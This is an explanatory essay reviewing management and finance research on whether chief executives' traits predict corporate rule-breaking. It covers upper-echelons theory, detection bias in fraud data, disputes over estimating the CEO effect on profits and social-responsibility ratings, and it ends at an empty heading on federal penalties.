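# Chief executive traits and corporate rule-breaking: what management research shows and what it can predict

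## The theory that companies reflect their leaders, and how rule-breaking is measured

Management, finance and accounting researchers have spent some four decades studying how far a company's behaviour depends on the person who runs it. Some of this work examines whether facts about a chief executive, such as background, personality or having founded the firm, help predict whether the company will falsify its accounts, injure its workers, pollute or otherwise break rules. Boards would like to know this before they hire, and investors and regulators before they decide whom to watch. It also matters for the developers of the most advanced AI systems, because whether they keep their published safety commitments depends heavily on their own willingness to do so.

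Most of the evidence is statistical. Researchers typically take a large sample of listed companies, measure some trait of each chief executive, and compare the results with public records of fraud or fines. This is informative only if there is some reason to expect a leader's traits to show up in the company's conduct, and if the public record is a fair guide to who broke the rules. The first assumption is reasonably sound, but the second is more doubtful.

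### Why a leader's traits might matter

Research on chief executives and rule-breaking usually starts from upper-echelons theory, which holds that a company's choices partly reflect the experience, values and personality of its top managers. Hambrick and Mason (1984) proposed the theory in *Upper Echelons*. At the time, most scholars explained strategy by market conditions and industry structure, without considering the people who made the decisions, according to *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026).

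The theory builds on bounded rationality, the idea that decision-makers have too little knowledge and mental capacity to work out the best option in a complicated situation. Executives face more information than anyone can process, so their experience and values filter it, in three stages described by Bekos and Chari. Suppose a chief executive must decide whether to delay a product launch. First, her field of vision is limited. If she rose through sales, she may follow competitors' prices closely and never ask for the engineers' test results. Second, her perception is selective, so even if the results reach her desk, she may read only the summary. Third, she interprets what she has read. An ambiguous failure rate may look like an acceptable risk to someone whose earlier launches all went well, and like a warning to someone who once managed a recall. Two honest executives could therefore reach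 opposite decisions from the same facts.

The theory is hard to test because chief executives rarely take psychological tests. Hambrick and Mason therefore proposed using visible characteristics, such as age, education, career history and shareholdings, as stand-ins for an executive's psychology. Hambrick's *Upper echelons theory* (2007) later put personality in the theory's central premise, alongside experience and values. In *Upper Echelons Theory* (2016), an entry in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, Hambrick counted dozens of studies that confirm the basic logic.

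Bekos and Chari report two criticisms that are important for studying misconduct. First, age and schooling are noisy guides to a person's psychology, so a correlation between such a characteristic and a company's behaviour leaves the mechanism in a "black box". Second, boards choose chief executives deliberately. A board that wants aggressive growth may hire someone known for it, and a later violation could then result as much from the board's wishes as from the chief executive. The second criticism seems to me more damaging for prediction, because it leaves open whether a different person in the same job would have behaved differently.

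### Limits on what one person can do

Other scholars have long doubted that individual executives make much difference. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, trace this doubt to two schools of thought. Population ecologists argue that organisations are too inert to change course when a leader wants them to, and institutional theorists argue that pressure to conform makes companies in the same field resemble one another. A new chief executive inherits factories and staff that cannot easily switch to other work, faces legal barriers to entering or leaving a market, and must keep the company looking legitimate to customers and officials.

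Hambrick and Finkelstein offered a way to reconcile the two camps in 1987 with the idea of managerial discretion, which is how much freedom a chief executive has given the industry, the law, the board and the company's resources. A leader's traits should show in what the company does when discretion is wide, but almost anyone in the job would do much the same when it is narrow. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) traces this freedom to the industry, the company and the executive. Fast-growing markets, volatile demand and products that differ a lot between competitors increase discretion, while heavy regulation, a few dominant firms or powerful suppliers reduce it. Within the company, size, age and an ingrained culture reduce discretion, while spare cash increases it. Executives who believe they control events also have more discretion, because they see options that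 more fatalistic colleagues miss.

There is some evidence for the idea. Bekos and Chari cite research in which top managers' characteristics influenced strategic change more in the computer industry than in natural gas, and other work in which chief executives' characteristics mattered more for performance in the United States than in Japan. *Managerial Style*, an economic model of how executives allocate scarce attention, also supports the idea for complex environments. In the model, managers in these environments concentrate on what they already know best, so small differences in expertise can grow into large differences in company behaviour. In simpler environments, the way managers allocate attention dampens those differences.

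It is less clear how discretion affects rule-breaking. A heavily regulated company gives its leader fewer lawful options, but it also has more rules to break. Violations are also not always as closely tied to the chief executive's own decisions as strategy is. A chief executive may be directly responsible for false accounts, while an injury in a warehouse usually results from many people's decisions. Wernicke and colleagues raise a similar concern about profits, which depend on chance and on much else outside an executive's control. This is one reason why estimates of the CEO effect (the share of variation in an outcome that a statistical model attributes to who is chief executive) need careful reading.

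### How a leader can cause a violation

The simplest way for a leader to cause corporate rule-breaking is to order it or take part in it. In *CEO Wrongdoing*, a review of 54 management articles, Schnatterly, Gangloff and Tuschke (2018) cite the American companies WorldCom, Enron and Tyco, whose chief executives they hold directly responsible for frauds running to billions of dollars.

A chief executive can also set targets and budgets that make rules harder to follow, without ordering anyone to break them. At the bank Wells Fargo, employees created millions of fake accounts. Schnatterly and colleagues note that the chief executive took no direct part, but that most accounts trace the scandal to his strategy of selling each customer more products, under the slogan "eight is great", and to the incentives attached to it. Similarly, if head office cuts maintenance spending but keeps the same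 production target, a plant manager has to miss the target or skip inspections, and head office may never learn which ones the manager skipped.

Leaders also signal what the company will tolerate. Employees notice who gets promoted and what happens to a colleague who reports a problem. Schnatterly and colleagues describe companies that keep formal controls for outsiders to see but have a working culture of ignoring them. They also cite research in which wrongdoing was generally lower where employees blew the whistle, although fear of reprisal discourages it.

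An order may survive in an email or a witness's testimony, and a sales target in a board paper, but tolerance often leaves no evidence. A statistical link between a trait and a company's violations usually cannot show which of these routes was involved. But the route matters for remedies, because an independent audit might catch a falsified ledger and do very little about an impossible production target.

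### Pressure, opportunity and rationalization

The standard account of why people commit fraud comes from the criminologist Donald Cressey's work in the early 1950s, and auditors still use it to assess risk. It has three elements: a felt need to commit the offence (pressure), the ability to commit it without expecting detection or punishment (opportunity), and a way of explaining the act to oneself as acceptable (rationalization). Schnatterly and colleagues extend this account from fraud to chief executives' wrongdoing in general.

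Researchers find that much of the pressure to break rules has little to do with who the chief executive is. Studies consistently link stock options, which pay off when the share price rises, to fraudulent reporting, and one also links them to product safety problems. Activist shareholders and falling behind competitors add pressure too. Success can also add pressure, because investors come to expect more of a company that has done well.

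Opportunity also comes largely from the setting. Complicated companies are harder for outsiders to understand, and their chief executives are more likely to misreport. Boards matter too, but one study in the review found that the independence of the board and its audit committee had essentially no relation to whether a company later corrected its earnings. The same study linked having an independent director with financial expertise to less misconduct. Long-serving directors know the business better but may have become friends with the chief executive.

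The reviewers treat only rationalization as inherent to the chief executive, and they place research on narcissism, personal ethics and demographic traits under it. Some of that evidence conflicts. One study associated the lack of a business degree with more fraud, while earlier work had suggested that business education might encourage it. Even rationalization can be influenced from outside, since it is easier to excuse something when "everyone is doing it". Between 1996 and 2005, for example, many companies backdated stock options, choosing a grant date after the fact to make the options more valuable, and the practice spread through directors who sat on several boards.

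The elements overlap somewhat, since an executive who craves admiration may feel more pressure from an earnings target than a colleague would. Schnatterly and colleagues also point out that researchers have rarely tested how the elements interact. Still, personality is one of several elements, and a study that measures only personality may attribute to it effects caused by pay or a weak board. Research summarised by NTU (2025), a university in Singapore, similarly sorts misreporting cases by whether they arose from executive greed, pressure to meet financial targets or weak internal controls. The resulting severity score predicted the stock market's reaction to a fraud more accurately.

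### What counts as rule-breaking

Researchers use "misconduct" to describe several quite different outcomes. One is accounting fraud, which the American Accounting Association defines as the intentional manipulation of financial statements in a way that harms investors. Intent is hard to observe from outside, so researchers rely on public events that tend to accompany it.

| Outcome | Usual record | Main difficulty |
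|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud | Enforcement releases (AAERs), the notices in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission announces accounting or auditing cases | The regulator pursues only some cases |
| Restatement | A company's correction of earlier accounts | Some corrections follow honest mistakes |
| Securities lawsuit | Class actions by shareholders | A sharp fall in the share price can prompt a suit without fraud |
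| Safety, labour and environmental offences | Penalties imposed by government agencies | Agencies differ in how often they inspect and how heavily they fine |

According to Schnatterly and colleagues, restatements have been the most common measure in management research over the past two decades. Most studies record only whether an event happened, so a small correction can count the same as an enormous one. The American Accounting Association recommends combining public enforcement with private lawsuits to measure fraud more accurately.

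Researchers studying offences outside the accounts often use Violation Tracker, a database of US regulatory penalties against companies compiled by the non-profit Good Jobs First. *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes* (Kutter, 2022) uses it to assemble 28,590 violations by listed companies between 2000 and 2018, from the enforcement actions of more than 50 federal agencies. The penalties came to about $57.3 billion, or roughly $2 million a violation. The offences range from financial misconduct to unsafe workplaces, unfair employment practices and environmental damage, and there is no strong reason to assume the same traits lie behind all of them. Inflating revenue takes knowledge of the accounts and probably the help of a few senior people, whereas a pattern of safety violations can build up across dozens of sites over years. Until someone tests the link, a finding about which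 traits predict fraud is at best weak evidence about which traits predict safety violations.

### Committing an offence and being caught

Every record in the table shares one limitation. A violation appears in it only if somebody committed an offence and somebody else detected it and acted. As a formula:

P(recorded violation) = P(offence) × P(detection, given an offence)

A chief executive's traits can affect how often companies commit fraud, how often they are caught, or both. In an invented example, 10 percent of companies with ordinary chief executives commit fraud and investigators catch 40 percent of those, so 4 percent end up with a record. If a certain kind of leader raises the rate of fraud to 15 percent but conceals it better, so that investigators catch only 25 percent, the recorded rate is 3.75 percent. The group that commits more fraud then appears to commit slightly less. The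 error can also run in the other direction. A famous chief executive may attract journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. If that raised detection from 40 to 60 percent with no change in behaviour, the recorded rate would rise from 4 to 6 percent, and fame would appear to cause fraud.

Wang (2005) pointed out in *Securities Fraud* that a variable can have opposite effects on whether fraud is committed and whether it is detected, which hides its overall effect in data on detected cases. For example, Kuang and Lee found in *Corporate fraud and external social connectedness of independent directors* that well-connected independent directors made no difference to whether a company committed fraud, but that a one-standard-deviation increase in their connections cut the likelihood of detection by 22.5 percent. Someone who counted only detected frauds would wrongly conclude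 that these directors prevent fraud.

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, measured the share of top executives and directors appointed during the current chief executive's tenure, reasoning that people tend to owe something to whoever brought them in. A higher share was associated with more fraud and with less detection of the fraud that occurred. Causation could run the other way, since a chief executive with something to hide might pack the board with allies. The researchers therefore also used the deaths of executives and directors, which open up posts for reasons presumably unrelated to fraud, and the relationship held. Of the usual safeguards, only an independent audit committee helped to counteract it. These findings concern a chief executive's position more than his or her personality, and in Cressey's terms they are mostly about opportunity.

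Researchers need a statistical model to separate the chance that a company commits fraud from the chance that it is caught, because nobody has a list of undetected frauds. Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, recommend a bivariate probit with partial observability. This model estimates two equations together, one for whether a company misstated its accounts and one for whether anyone would discover it, and treats a restatement as a case where both happened. They re-examined three earlier restatement studies with this method to show why the separation matters, and they say researchers often overlook the problem. In practice, the method works best when researchers can identify a variable that affects only the offence or only its detection, but such variables are scarce and open to dispute.

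Fines for safety or pollution violations have a similar problem, because they depend on where inspectors go and whether employees complain. Comparing companies within one industry removes some differences in inspection, but not those between individual companies. A company that encourages staff to report hazards could easily have more recorded violations than a rival whose staff have learned to keep quiet.

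## How much of a company's results depends on its chief executive

Most attempts to measure how much chief executives matter look at profits rather than rule-breaking. Every listed company reports its profits each year, so researchers don't have to wait for a regulator to catch anyone. These studies are also relevant to misconduct because, as Hambrick and Quigley (2014) point out in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, a chief executive's attributes can matter only to the extent that chief executives do. If companies performed the same whoever ran them, narcissism or overconfidence would probably not change much.

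Published estimates of the CEO effect range from about 4 percent to almost 40 percent of the variation in profitability. Most of that spread comes from differences in statistical method, particularly in how each method treats luck.

### Splitting up the variation in profits

The standard method is variance decomposition, which splits the variation in an outcome into parts attributed to year, industry, company and chief executive. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor brought it to the study of business leaders in 1972, with data on 167 American companies between 1946 and 1965. The underlying model is simple:

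return on assets = year + industry + company + chief executive + unexplained remainder

Return on assets is a year's profit as a percentage of the value of what the company owns. Each observation, called a firm-year, covers one company in one year. The researcher first predicts return on assets from the calendar year alone, which captures booms and recessions. She then adds a separate term for each industry, then for each company, and finally for each chief executive. After each step she records the rise in R-squared, the share of all the variation in return on assets that the model accounts for. The CEO effect is the rise at the last step.

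*Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) is a typical example, based on 20,348 firm-years from large American companies between 1993 and 2012. The year accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation in return on assets, the industry for 9.3 percent, the company for 25.8 percent and the chief executive for 18.0 percent. The remaining 44.4 percent was unexplained.

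An effect of 18 percent describes how far results under different chief executives depart, in either direction, from what the year, industry and company would predict. It is not the share of profits that chief executives produce. Return on assets in this sample had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. Variance is measured in squared units, so 18 percent of it corresponds to a typical departure of √0.18 × 7.6, or about 3.2 points. That would be a substantial difference for a company that normally earns 4 or 5 percent on its assets.

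Lieberson and O'Connor put the CEO effect at 14.5 percent, using return on sales. Later American studies listed by Hambrick and Quigley found effects of 8.7 to 31.6 percent, mostly between 10 and 20. Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers. Pfeffer and Salancik wrote in 1978 that the influence of industry and company "dwarfed" that of administrators, while Hambrick later cited the 10 to 20 percent range as evidence of considerable influence. Lieberson and O'Connor expressed some support for both views in their article.

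Lieberson and O'Connor recorded a change of leader whenever a company got a new president or chairman, because American companies rarely used the title of chief executive officer before the mid-1970s. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, think this almost certainly introduced considerable error. For their own study, they searched newspapers and company filings to find out who was actually in charge, and assembled 18,467 firm-years of data from 1,015 companies over six decades.

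They found that the CEO effect on return on assets rose from 7.8 percent in 1950–1969 to 10.8 percent in 1970–1989 and 15.7 percent in 1990–2009. It also rose for return on sales and for the ratio of market value to book value. They suggest the effect grew because shareholders began to demand bolder action, markets changed faster, and executives had more strategies to choose from. In the terms of upper-echelons theory, managerial discretion may have widened.

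Chance probably accounts for part of the increase in the share attributed to chief executives. The unexplained share of the variation in return on assets also doubled, from 22.9 to 46.7 percent. Separate terms for hundreds of chief executives will fit some of this unexplained variation by accident, and there was more of it to fit in the later period. Chance is unlikely to account for the whole increase, since a method less prone to such accidental fits also showed a rise, from 13.8 to 22.9 percent.

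### Why the order matters

The estimated CEO effect depends heavily on when researchers add the CEO terms to the model. Quigley and Graffin found an effect of 52.8 percent when they added them first and 18.0 percent when they added them last.

This happens because the two sets of terms overlap. Knowing who was chief executive almost always identifies the company, so CEO terms that go in first also pick up everything lasting about the company, such as its brands and patents, while company terms that go in first pick up much of what the chief executives did. The problem is worst for long-serving leaders. Someone who runs a company for 18 of the 20 years in the data largely sets its average, so she looks unremarkable when the researcher compares her with it.

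Most researchers put the chief executive last because the industry and the company were usually there before the person arrived. This rule is cautious, but it attributes the ambiguous variation to the industry and company purely by convention. Multilevel modelling instead estimates all the parts together. It groups years under chief executives, chief executives within companies, and companies within industries. It then estimates how much more alike a company's results are in two years under the same chief executive than in two years under different ones. Quigley and Graffin obtained a CEO effect of 21.8 percent this way.

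### Judging chief executives against what they inherited

Hambrick and Quigley have a more basic objection to using a company's average over the whole period as the standard of comparison. Suppose three chief executives run a company for equal terms, in a stable economy and industry, and its return on assets averages 5 percent under the first, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. The company's overall average is 9, so the second chief executive scores 1 and the third scores 3. Yet the second doubled the company's profitability, while the third added a little to a business that was already doing well. The second would score 5 and the third 2 if each were compared with the return they inherited.

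The conventional comparison thus counts both a leader's own good years and her successor's against her, so leaving the company in better condition makes her look worse.

Hambrick and Quigley's alternative, "CEO in Context", replaces the long-run averages with three measures. One is the profitability of the rest of the industry in the same year. The other two describe the company just before the chief executive took over: its return on assets in the previous two years, and its market value relative to book value compared with others in its industry. Using data on 830 chief executives at 315 American companies, they found a CEO effect of 38.5 percent on return on assets, compared with 16.3 and 20.4 percent using conventional methods.

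The change in method can turn a low individual score into a high one, as it did for Lou Gerstner of IBM. He took over in 1993, after two years when the company's return on assets averaged −4.4 percent. It averaged 5.2 percent during his tenure and 9.4 percent under his successor, Sam Palmisano. Gerstner is widely credited with saving the company, but the conventional method put him 3.7 points below expectation, in the bottom fifth of the sample. He was 6.0 points above expectation under the new method, in the top tenth.

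The new method makes more sense as a way to judge Gerstner, but 38.5 percent is a more doubtful estimate of how much chief executives matter in general, because the model may now attribute a company's lasting strengths to them. Hambrick and Quigley deny that this happens automatically, arguing that a chief executive can stand out only by departing from inherited conditions and from competitors. In their fitted model, however, each extra point of inherited profitability raises the expected return by only 0.26 points. If a company's patents earn it ten points more than its competitors no matter who is in charge, inherited profitability accounts for 2.6 of those points, and the company's high market value accounts for some of the rest. The model attributes the remainder to each chief executive in turn, though none of them changed anything.

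A separate test by Hambrick and Quigley gives the method some support. They sorted industries by managerial discretion, using earlier ratings in which computers scored high and natural gas transmission low. As the theory predicts, the CEO effect rose with discretion, from 28.3 percent in the low group to 35.0 percent in the middle group and 42.4 percent in the high group. The conventional methods gave their lowest figures for the middle group. This is decent evidence that chief executives matter more where they have more freedom, but it does not show that the method's estimate of the overall CEO effect is right.

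### How much of the effect is chance

In 2014, the management scholar Markus Fitza argued that the standard method would find a large CEO effect even if chief executives had no effect on company results.

Some arithmetic shows why. Take 1,000 firm-years of purely random numbers and divide them among 200 imaginary chief executives, five years each. Some of these people will have a run of high numbers and others a run of low ones. A model with a separate term for each person matches each person's average exactly, and counts the differences between those averages as explained. The 1,000 numbers can vary around their overall average in 999 independent ways, and 200 separate averages can capture 199 of them. The expected R-squared is therefore

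(200 − 1) / (1,000 − 1) = 199/999 ≈ 20 percent

although there is nothing to explain.

Fitza kept the companies, industries, years and chief executives from real data but replaced the profits with random numbers. The CEO effect, the share of variation in profits attributed to the chief executive, averaged 13.3 percent over 100 trials, compared with 17.7 percent for the real profits. He concluded that a CEO effect of only 3.9 to 5.0 percent could clearly be distinguished from chance.

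Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise and got an effect of 11.0 percent from random numbers, almost exactly what the counting argument predicts. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so the CEO terms added 2,228 averages to those the company terms had already fitted. Dividing 2,228 by 20,347 gives 11.0 percent. Quigley and Graffin accept that the artefact exists but argue that Fitza misjudged its size in real data.

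Their main tool is adjusted R-squared, which makes a deduction for the number of terms in the model:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of averages fitted. In the invented example, R² is 199/999, n is 1,000 and k is 200, and the adjusted figure comes to exactly zero. The same correction takes less away from real profits, because only part of their variation behaves like random noise. Quigley and Graffin's results show how much the choice of method matters:

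| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive added first | 52.8% | 18.0% |
| Chief executive added last | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Added last, adjusted R² | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

On this evidence, subtracting the random result from the real one, as Fitza did, removes too much. Adjusted R-squared also lowers the "CEO in Context" estimate. With 830 chief executives in 4,866 firm-years, it falls from 38.5 percent to about 30. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) replicated that study on a much larger American sample and generally confirmed a high CEO effect, but they also found that adjusted R-squared reduced it markedly and that the results depended on the sample's characteristics.

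Adjusted R-squared works only if each year's luck is independent of the last, as it was in Fitza's experiment with random numbers. A company's luck usually carries over from year to year. A successful drug brings in money for a decade, and a lawsuit can drain profits for years. Suppose the 1,000 random numbers in the example have a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next within each person's tenure. The 200 chief executives still affect nothing, but they now "explain" about 44 percent of the variation, and the adjusted figure is about 31 percent instead of zero. In a real study, the company terms would absorb only part of this. A multilevel model has a similar problem, because it estimates the chief executive's effect from how much years under the same person resemble each other, and neighbouring years resemble each other anyway.

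In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) reported that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects performance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method the researcher uses.

Quigley and Graffin had already conceded part of this, accepting that their methods cannot rule out luck that coincides with a chief executive's tenure. They give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors. They expect such luck to cancel out over many chief executives, since bad luck should hide good leadership about as often as good luck is mistaken for it. That would be true of an average, but the CEO effect is a share of variance, and the variances from independent sources add up. If skill typically moves profits by 3 points and tenure-long luck also moves them by 3 points, the variance between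 chief executives is 9 + 9 = 18, twice what skill alone would produce. Luck would shrink the estimate only if worse leaders tended to have better luck.

Another of their results supports their case better. When they matched chief executives with profits from later years, the CEO effect rose slightly at a delay of one year and fell substantially at two and three. If the effect came only from runs of luck unrelated to who was in office, shifting the dates should make little difference. However, boards often dismiss chief executives after bad results, so a change of leader may coincide with a change of fortune that would have happened anyway.

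The dispute continues. Quigley and colleagues (2021) describe growing evidence that the CEO effect is substantial and varies between countries. Chief executives probably make some difference to profits, and luck alone does not easily explain the differences between high- and low-discretion industries. Still, the estimates of 13 and 22 percent include an unknown amount of luck that lasts about as long as a chief executive's tenure.

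### Following managers from one company to another

A better way to separate a manager's effect from a company's is to follow the same person across companies. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) did this in *Managing with Style*, using American data from 1969 to 1999. They found slightly over 500 top managers who had worked for at least three years at each of two or more companies. The sample covered about 600 companies. The managers included finance chiefs and heads of divisions, and only 117 moved from one chief executive post to another.

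Bertrand and Schoar studied company policies, such as how much a company borrows. For each policy, they first accounted for the year, the company's usual level, and changing circumstances such as its size and profitability. They then added a fixed effect for each manager who moved between companies, a constant that captures what was distinctive about the policy at both companies while that manager was there. If both companies borrowed unusually heavily during the manager's time, the fixed effect for borrowing will be high.

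Adding the managers to the regressions raised adjusted R-squared by more than four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions and 7 for dividends, but only 2 for the level of debt. For return on assets, it was a little over 5 points. Managers also differed substantially in their effect on return on assets. One at the 25th percentile lowered it by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 75th raised it by about 3.

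Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether a manager's record at the first company predicted what happened at the second, and it did for every policy they examined. If the first company carried one percentage point more debt than expected, the second tended to carry about half a point more. They then ran a placebo test to see whether their method would find an effect even when the manager couldn't have caused it. They pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years early and left on the day he really arrived. The link with the first company almost disappeared, so the policy changes seem to have come after the manager arrived.

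These findings do not show that the managers caused the changes, and Bertrand and Schoar say they are not estimating a causal effect. Critics of upper-echelons theory point out that boards choose managers deliberately, and the same problem applies here. A board that has decided to expand through acquisitions may wait for an experienced acquirer to arrive before it begins. The timing would then look the same whether the new manager brought the strategy or the board had already chosen it.

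### Unplanned departures and scrambled careers

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to separate chief executives' influence from the board's choices by looking at why chief executives left. They distinguished departures due to death, illness or ordinary retirement, which had nothing to do with the company's plans, from those in which the board probably wanted a change. If chief executives impose personal styles on companies, a company's policies should change more than usual when one leaves for such unrelated reasons and another takes over.

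The researchers found no unusual amount of change after the unplanned departures. After the other departures, they found abnormally large changes, which were even larger when the company probably had a wide choice of replacements. They interpret this to mean that boards choose chief executives based on the policies they expect each candidate to bring. If so, a chief executive can have a real influence on what the company does, but mostly when the board has sought it.

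When a chief executive dies, a board that is happy with its strategy may appoint someone very similar, perhaps the deputy. Policy will then stay much the same, even if a different sort of person would have changed it. The absence of unusual change therefore does not prove that executives are interchangeable, but it makes it less plausible that companies regularly change policy because of the accidental characteristics of whoever is in charge.

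Fee and colleagues also concluded that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to another, which contradicts the finding that a manager's style in a first job predicts their style in the second. They also argued that the usual significance test, the F-test, is the wrong tool for detecting styles. It tests the hypothesis that every manager in a group has zero effect, and a handful of unusual managers can be enough to reject that hypothesis.

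Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, challenged the statistical evidence itself. They first tried to reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's results and found generally weaker effects. They then ran a stricter placebo test, randomly assigning managers in the data to companies where they had never worked. These invented careers cannot reveal a manager's style, so the manager effects should have disappeared, but the results were generally as strong as those from the real careers.

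The clustering of good and bad years probably explains much of this. A manager's fixed effect covers two stretches of about five years each. Debt and dividends tend to stay high or low for several years at a time, so almost any five-year stretch will differ from the company's long-run average. Adding a term for that stretch will therefore improve the fit, even if the manager never worked there. Jarosiewicz and Ross conclude that the apparent explanatory power of manager effects may be largely a statistical artefact. They allow that managers may have styles too complex to see in financial statements. I think their result is the most damaging in this debate, because it shows that the method finds manager effects where there are known to be none.

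### The defenders' evidence and later estimates

*The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) had already answered the complaint about F-tests. It studied how strongly a company's share price moves with the whole stock market, and counted the managers who had individually significant effects on that relationship. Of 1,628 managers, about 81 should pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck, but 703 did, so a few unusual people cannot explain the result. This does not resolve the doubts raised by the later placebo test, because most of these managers worked at only two companies, which provides little data on each one, and the 81 expected by luck is a theoretical figure. A count from scrambled careers would be a better comparison, since it would show how many managers pass the threshold when their real jobs have no bearing on the result.

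Schoar and colleagues also cite work by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, who measured chief executives' influence by studying their stays in hospital and found significant effects on investment and profitability. This design avoids the hiring problem because a board does not choose when its chief executive falls ill. The findings are good evidence that having a chief executive at work matters, but weaker evidence that personal style does, because a company might suffer from the absence of any competent leader even if another competent leader would have made the same decisions.

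Coles and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance*, addressed a different weakness, the reliance on a small and perhaps unusual group of managers who change companies. Restricting their analysis to these movers would have cut their data from 129,294 yearly records of executives to 14,809, so they used a method that needs only some people to move. Suppose a finance chief leaves one company for another. Her record at both lets researchers estimate how the two companies differ, and they can then compare her colleagues across the two companies, even those who never moved. Enough such moves link many companies into one group.

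With this method, differences between managers accounted for 24.4 percent of the variation in return on assets, and lasting differences between companies accounted for 43.0 percent. For Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets, the figures were 39.0 and 35.6 percent. The manager shares cover up to five top executives at each company, so they are not directly comparable with the CEO effect. Coles and Li acknowledge that the estimates may be inaccurate where few people have moved between companies. The shares are also probably too high, because they come from ordinary R-squared, which is not adjusted for the noise that thousands of separate manager terms can fit.

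In the same study, Coles and Li also included characteristics they could observe directly, such as how long a manager had been in the job. These accounted for only 1.0 percent of the variation in return on assets and 0.4 percent for Tobin's Q. For predicting a company's behaviour from facts about its leader, this result matters more than the one for fixed effects, which capture everything constant about a manager. Bertrand and Schoar did find some links with visible characteristics. For example, chief executives born ten years later ran companies with about 2.5 percentage points more debt, and those with a business degree responded more to growth opportunities when they invested. But even if managers differ as much as the larger estimates imply, the facts that outsiders can easily look up explain very little of the difference in profits.

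## How much of a company's conduct depends on its chief executive

A chief executive can make good decisions and still report poor profits because the price of oil fell. She has more direct control over the company's conduct, such as whether it buys new pollution filters. The CEO effect might therefore be clearer in conduct than in profits.

Two large American studies give some support to the idea that a company's conduct depends on its chief executive. Wernicke and colleagues estimated the CEO effect on ratings of corporate social responsibility, and Kutter estimated it on penalties from federal agencies. Both found large effects, but the size of the estimates depends heavily on the method, and Kutter found very little effect on financial offences.

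### Social-responsibility ratings

Corporate social responsibility covers voluntary policies that go beyond what the law requires. Wernicke and colleagues chose it because they think it results from deliberate decisions and depends little on luck. Chief executives also often take charge of it. In a 2007 United Nations survey, 71 percent of companies named the chief executive as responsible for their strategy in this area.

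Most of the data come from KLD, a firm that rates listed American companies every year on community relations, diversity, treatment of employees, the environment, human rights and products. Its raters record whether a company has particular strengths and "concerns", and the researchers subtract the number of concerns from the number of strengths. The KLD sample covers 1,199 chief executives at 819 companies between 1993 and 2015. A smaller dataset, Asset4, uses more than 250 indicators and covers 380 chief executives at 298 companies.

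The researchers used "CEO in Context", the method for assessing chief executives against what they inherited. Their model first includes the year and the average rating of other companies in the industry. It then adds the company's own rating, profitability and financial slack in the two years before the chief executive took over. Separate terms for individual chief executives, added last, accounted for another 29.8 percent of the variation in KLD ratings and 30.3 percent in Asset4 ratings. Inherited conditions accounted for more, at 33.8 and 42.7 percent.

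Other methods gave lower figures for the KLD ratings:

| Method | Chief executives in sample | CEO effect |
|---|---|---|
| "CEO in Context" | 1,199 | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | 1,935 | 22.3% |
| Movers, plus others who ran the same companies | 159 | 15.3% |
| Chief executive added last | 1,935 | 12.7% |
| Movers only | 48 | 6.8% |

As with profits, the estimate is highest when the model has no separate term for each company, and less than half as large when the company term is added before the chief executive term.

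The lowest figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group of 48 people who each ran at least two companies. It is the most relevant to a board that wants to know whether a candidate's record elsewhere will be repeated at its own company, because it depends on what the same person's companies had in common. It probably understates how much chief executives matter overall, since people who ran only one company count towards the total variation but have no separate term in the model.

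### Irresponsible conduct and the board's choices

For the study of rule-breaking, the concerns are more useful than the overall rating. The CEO accounted for 26.5 percent of the variation in strengths and 21.2 percent in concerns. Industry and year together accounted for 3.9 percent of the variation in strengths but 22.8 percent in concerns. This makes sense, because an oil company will attract environmental complaints whoever runs it, while funding scholarships is largely the company's choice.

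The claim that luck plays little part is also less convincing for concerns. An explosion at a plant may be partly bad luck, and the resulting complaints can stay on a company's record for years. Wernicke and colleagues used adjusted R-squared, but that does not remove luck that lasts as long as a chief executive's tenure.

A board might also replace its chief executive and change its social policy at the same time. To address this, the researchers repeated the analysis on 359 successions that followed a death, an illness or an ordinary retirement, and found a CEO effect of 26.9 percent. Boards dismissing leaders to change course are therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect. However, the board still chose each successor, and may have picked someone to carry out a policy it already wanted. The test also doesn't compare the results with how far ratings drift when the chief executive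 stays. Fee and colleagues made such a comparison for financial policies, and found no unusual change after these types of departure.

Managerial discretion made a modest difference. The CEO effect was 32.7 percent in industries that allow chief executives a lot of freedom and 27.0 percent in those that allow little. It was 32.9 percent in companies where new chief executives inherited plentiful spare resources and 27.0 percent where they inherited few. Both results fit the theory, but the researchers give no margin of error for either gap. The industry gap is also much smaller than the 14 points that Hambrick and Quigley found for profits. One reason may be that the sample leaves out heavily regulated industries such as financial services. Another may be that chief executives keep considerable freedom over voluntary policies even where their commercial options are narrow. It is also possible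 that much of the 27 percent reflects something other than the chief executive, and so does not depend on discretion.

Even the concerns score does not record broken rules. Kutter cites research suggesting that commercial ratings reflect what companies disclose more than what they do. A new chief executive could raise a company's rating by hiring a sustainability team and publishing a long report, without changing anything in its factories. Wernicke and colleagues named corporate misconduct as a subject for future studies of the CEO effect.

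### Federal penalties

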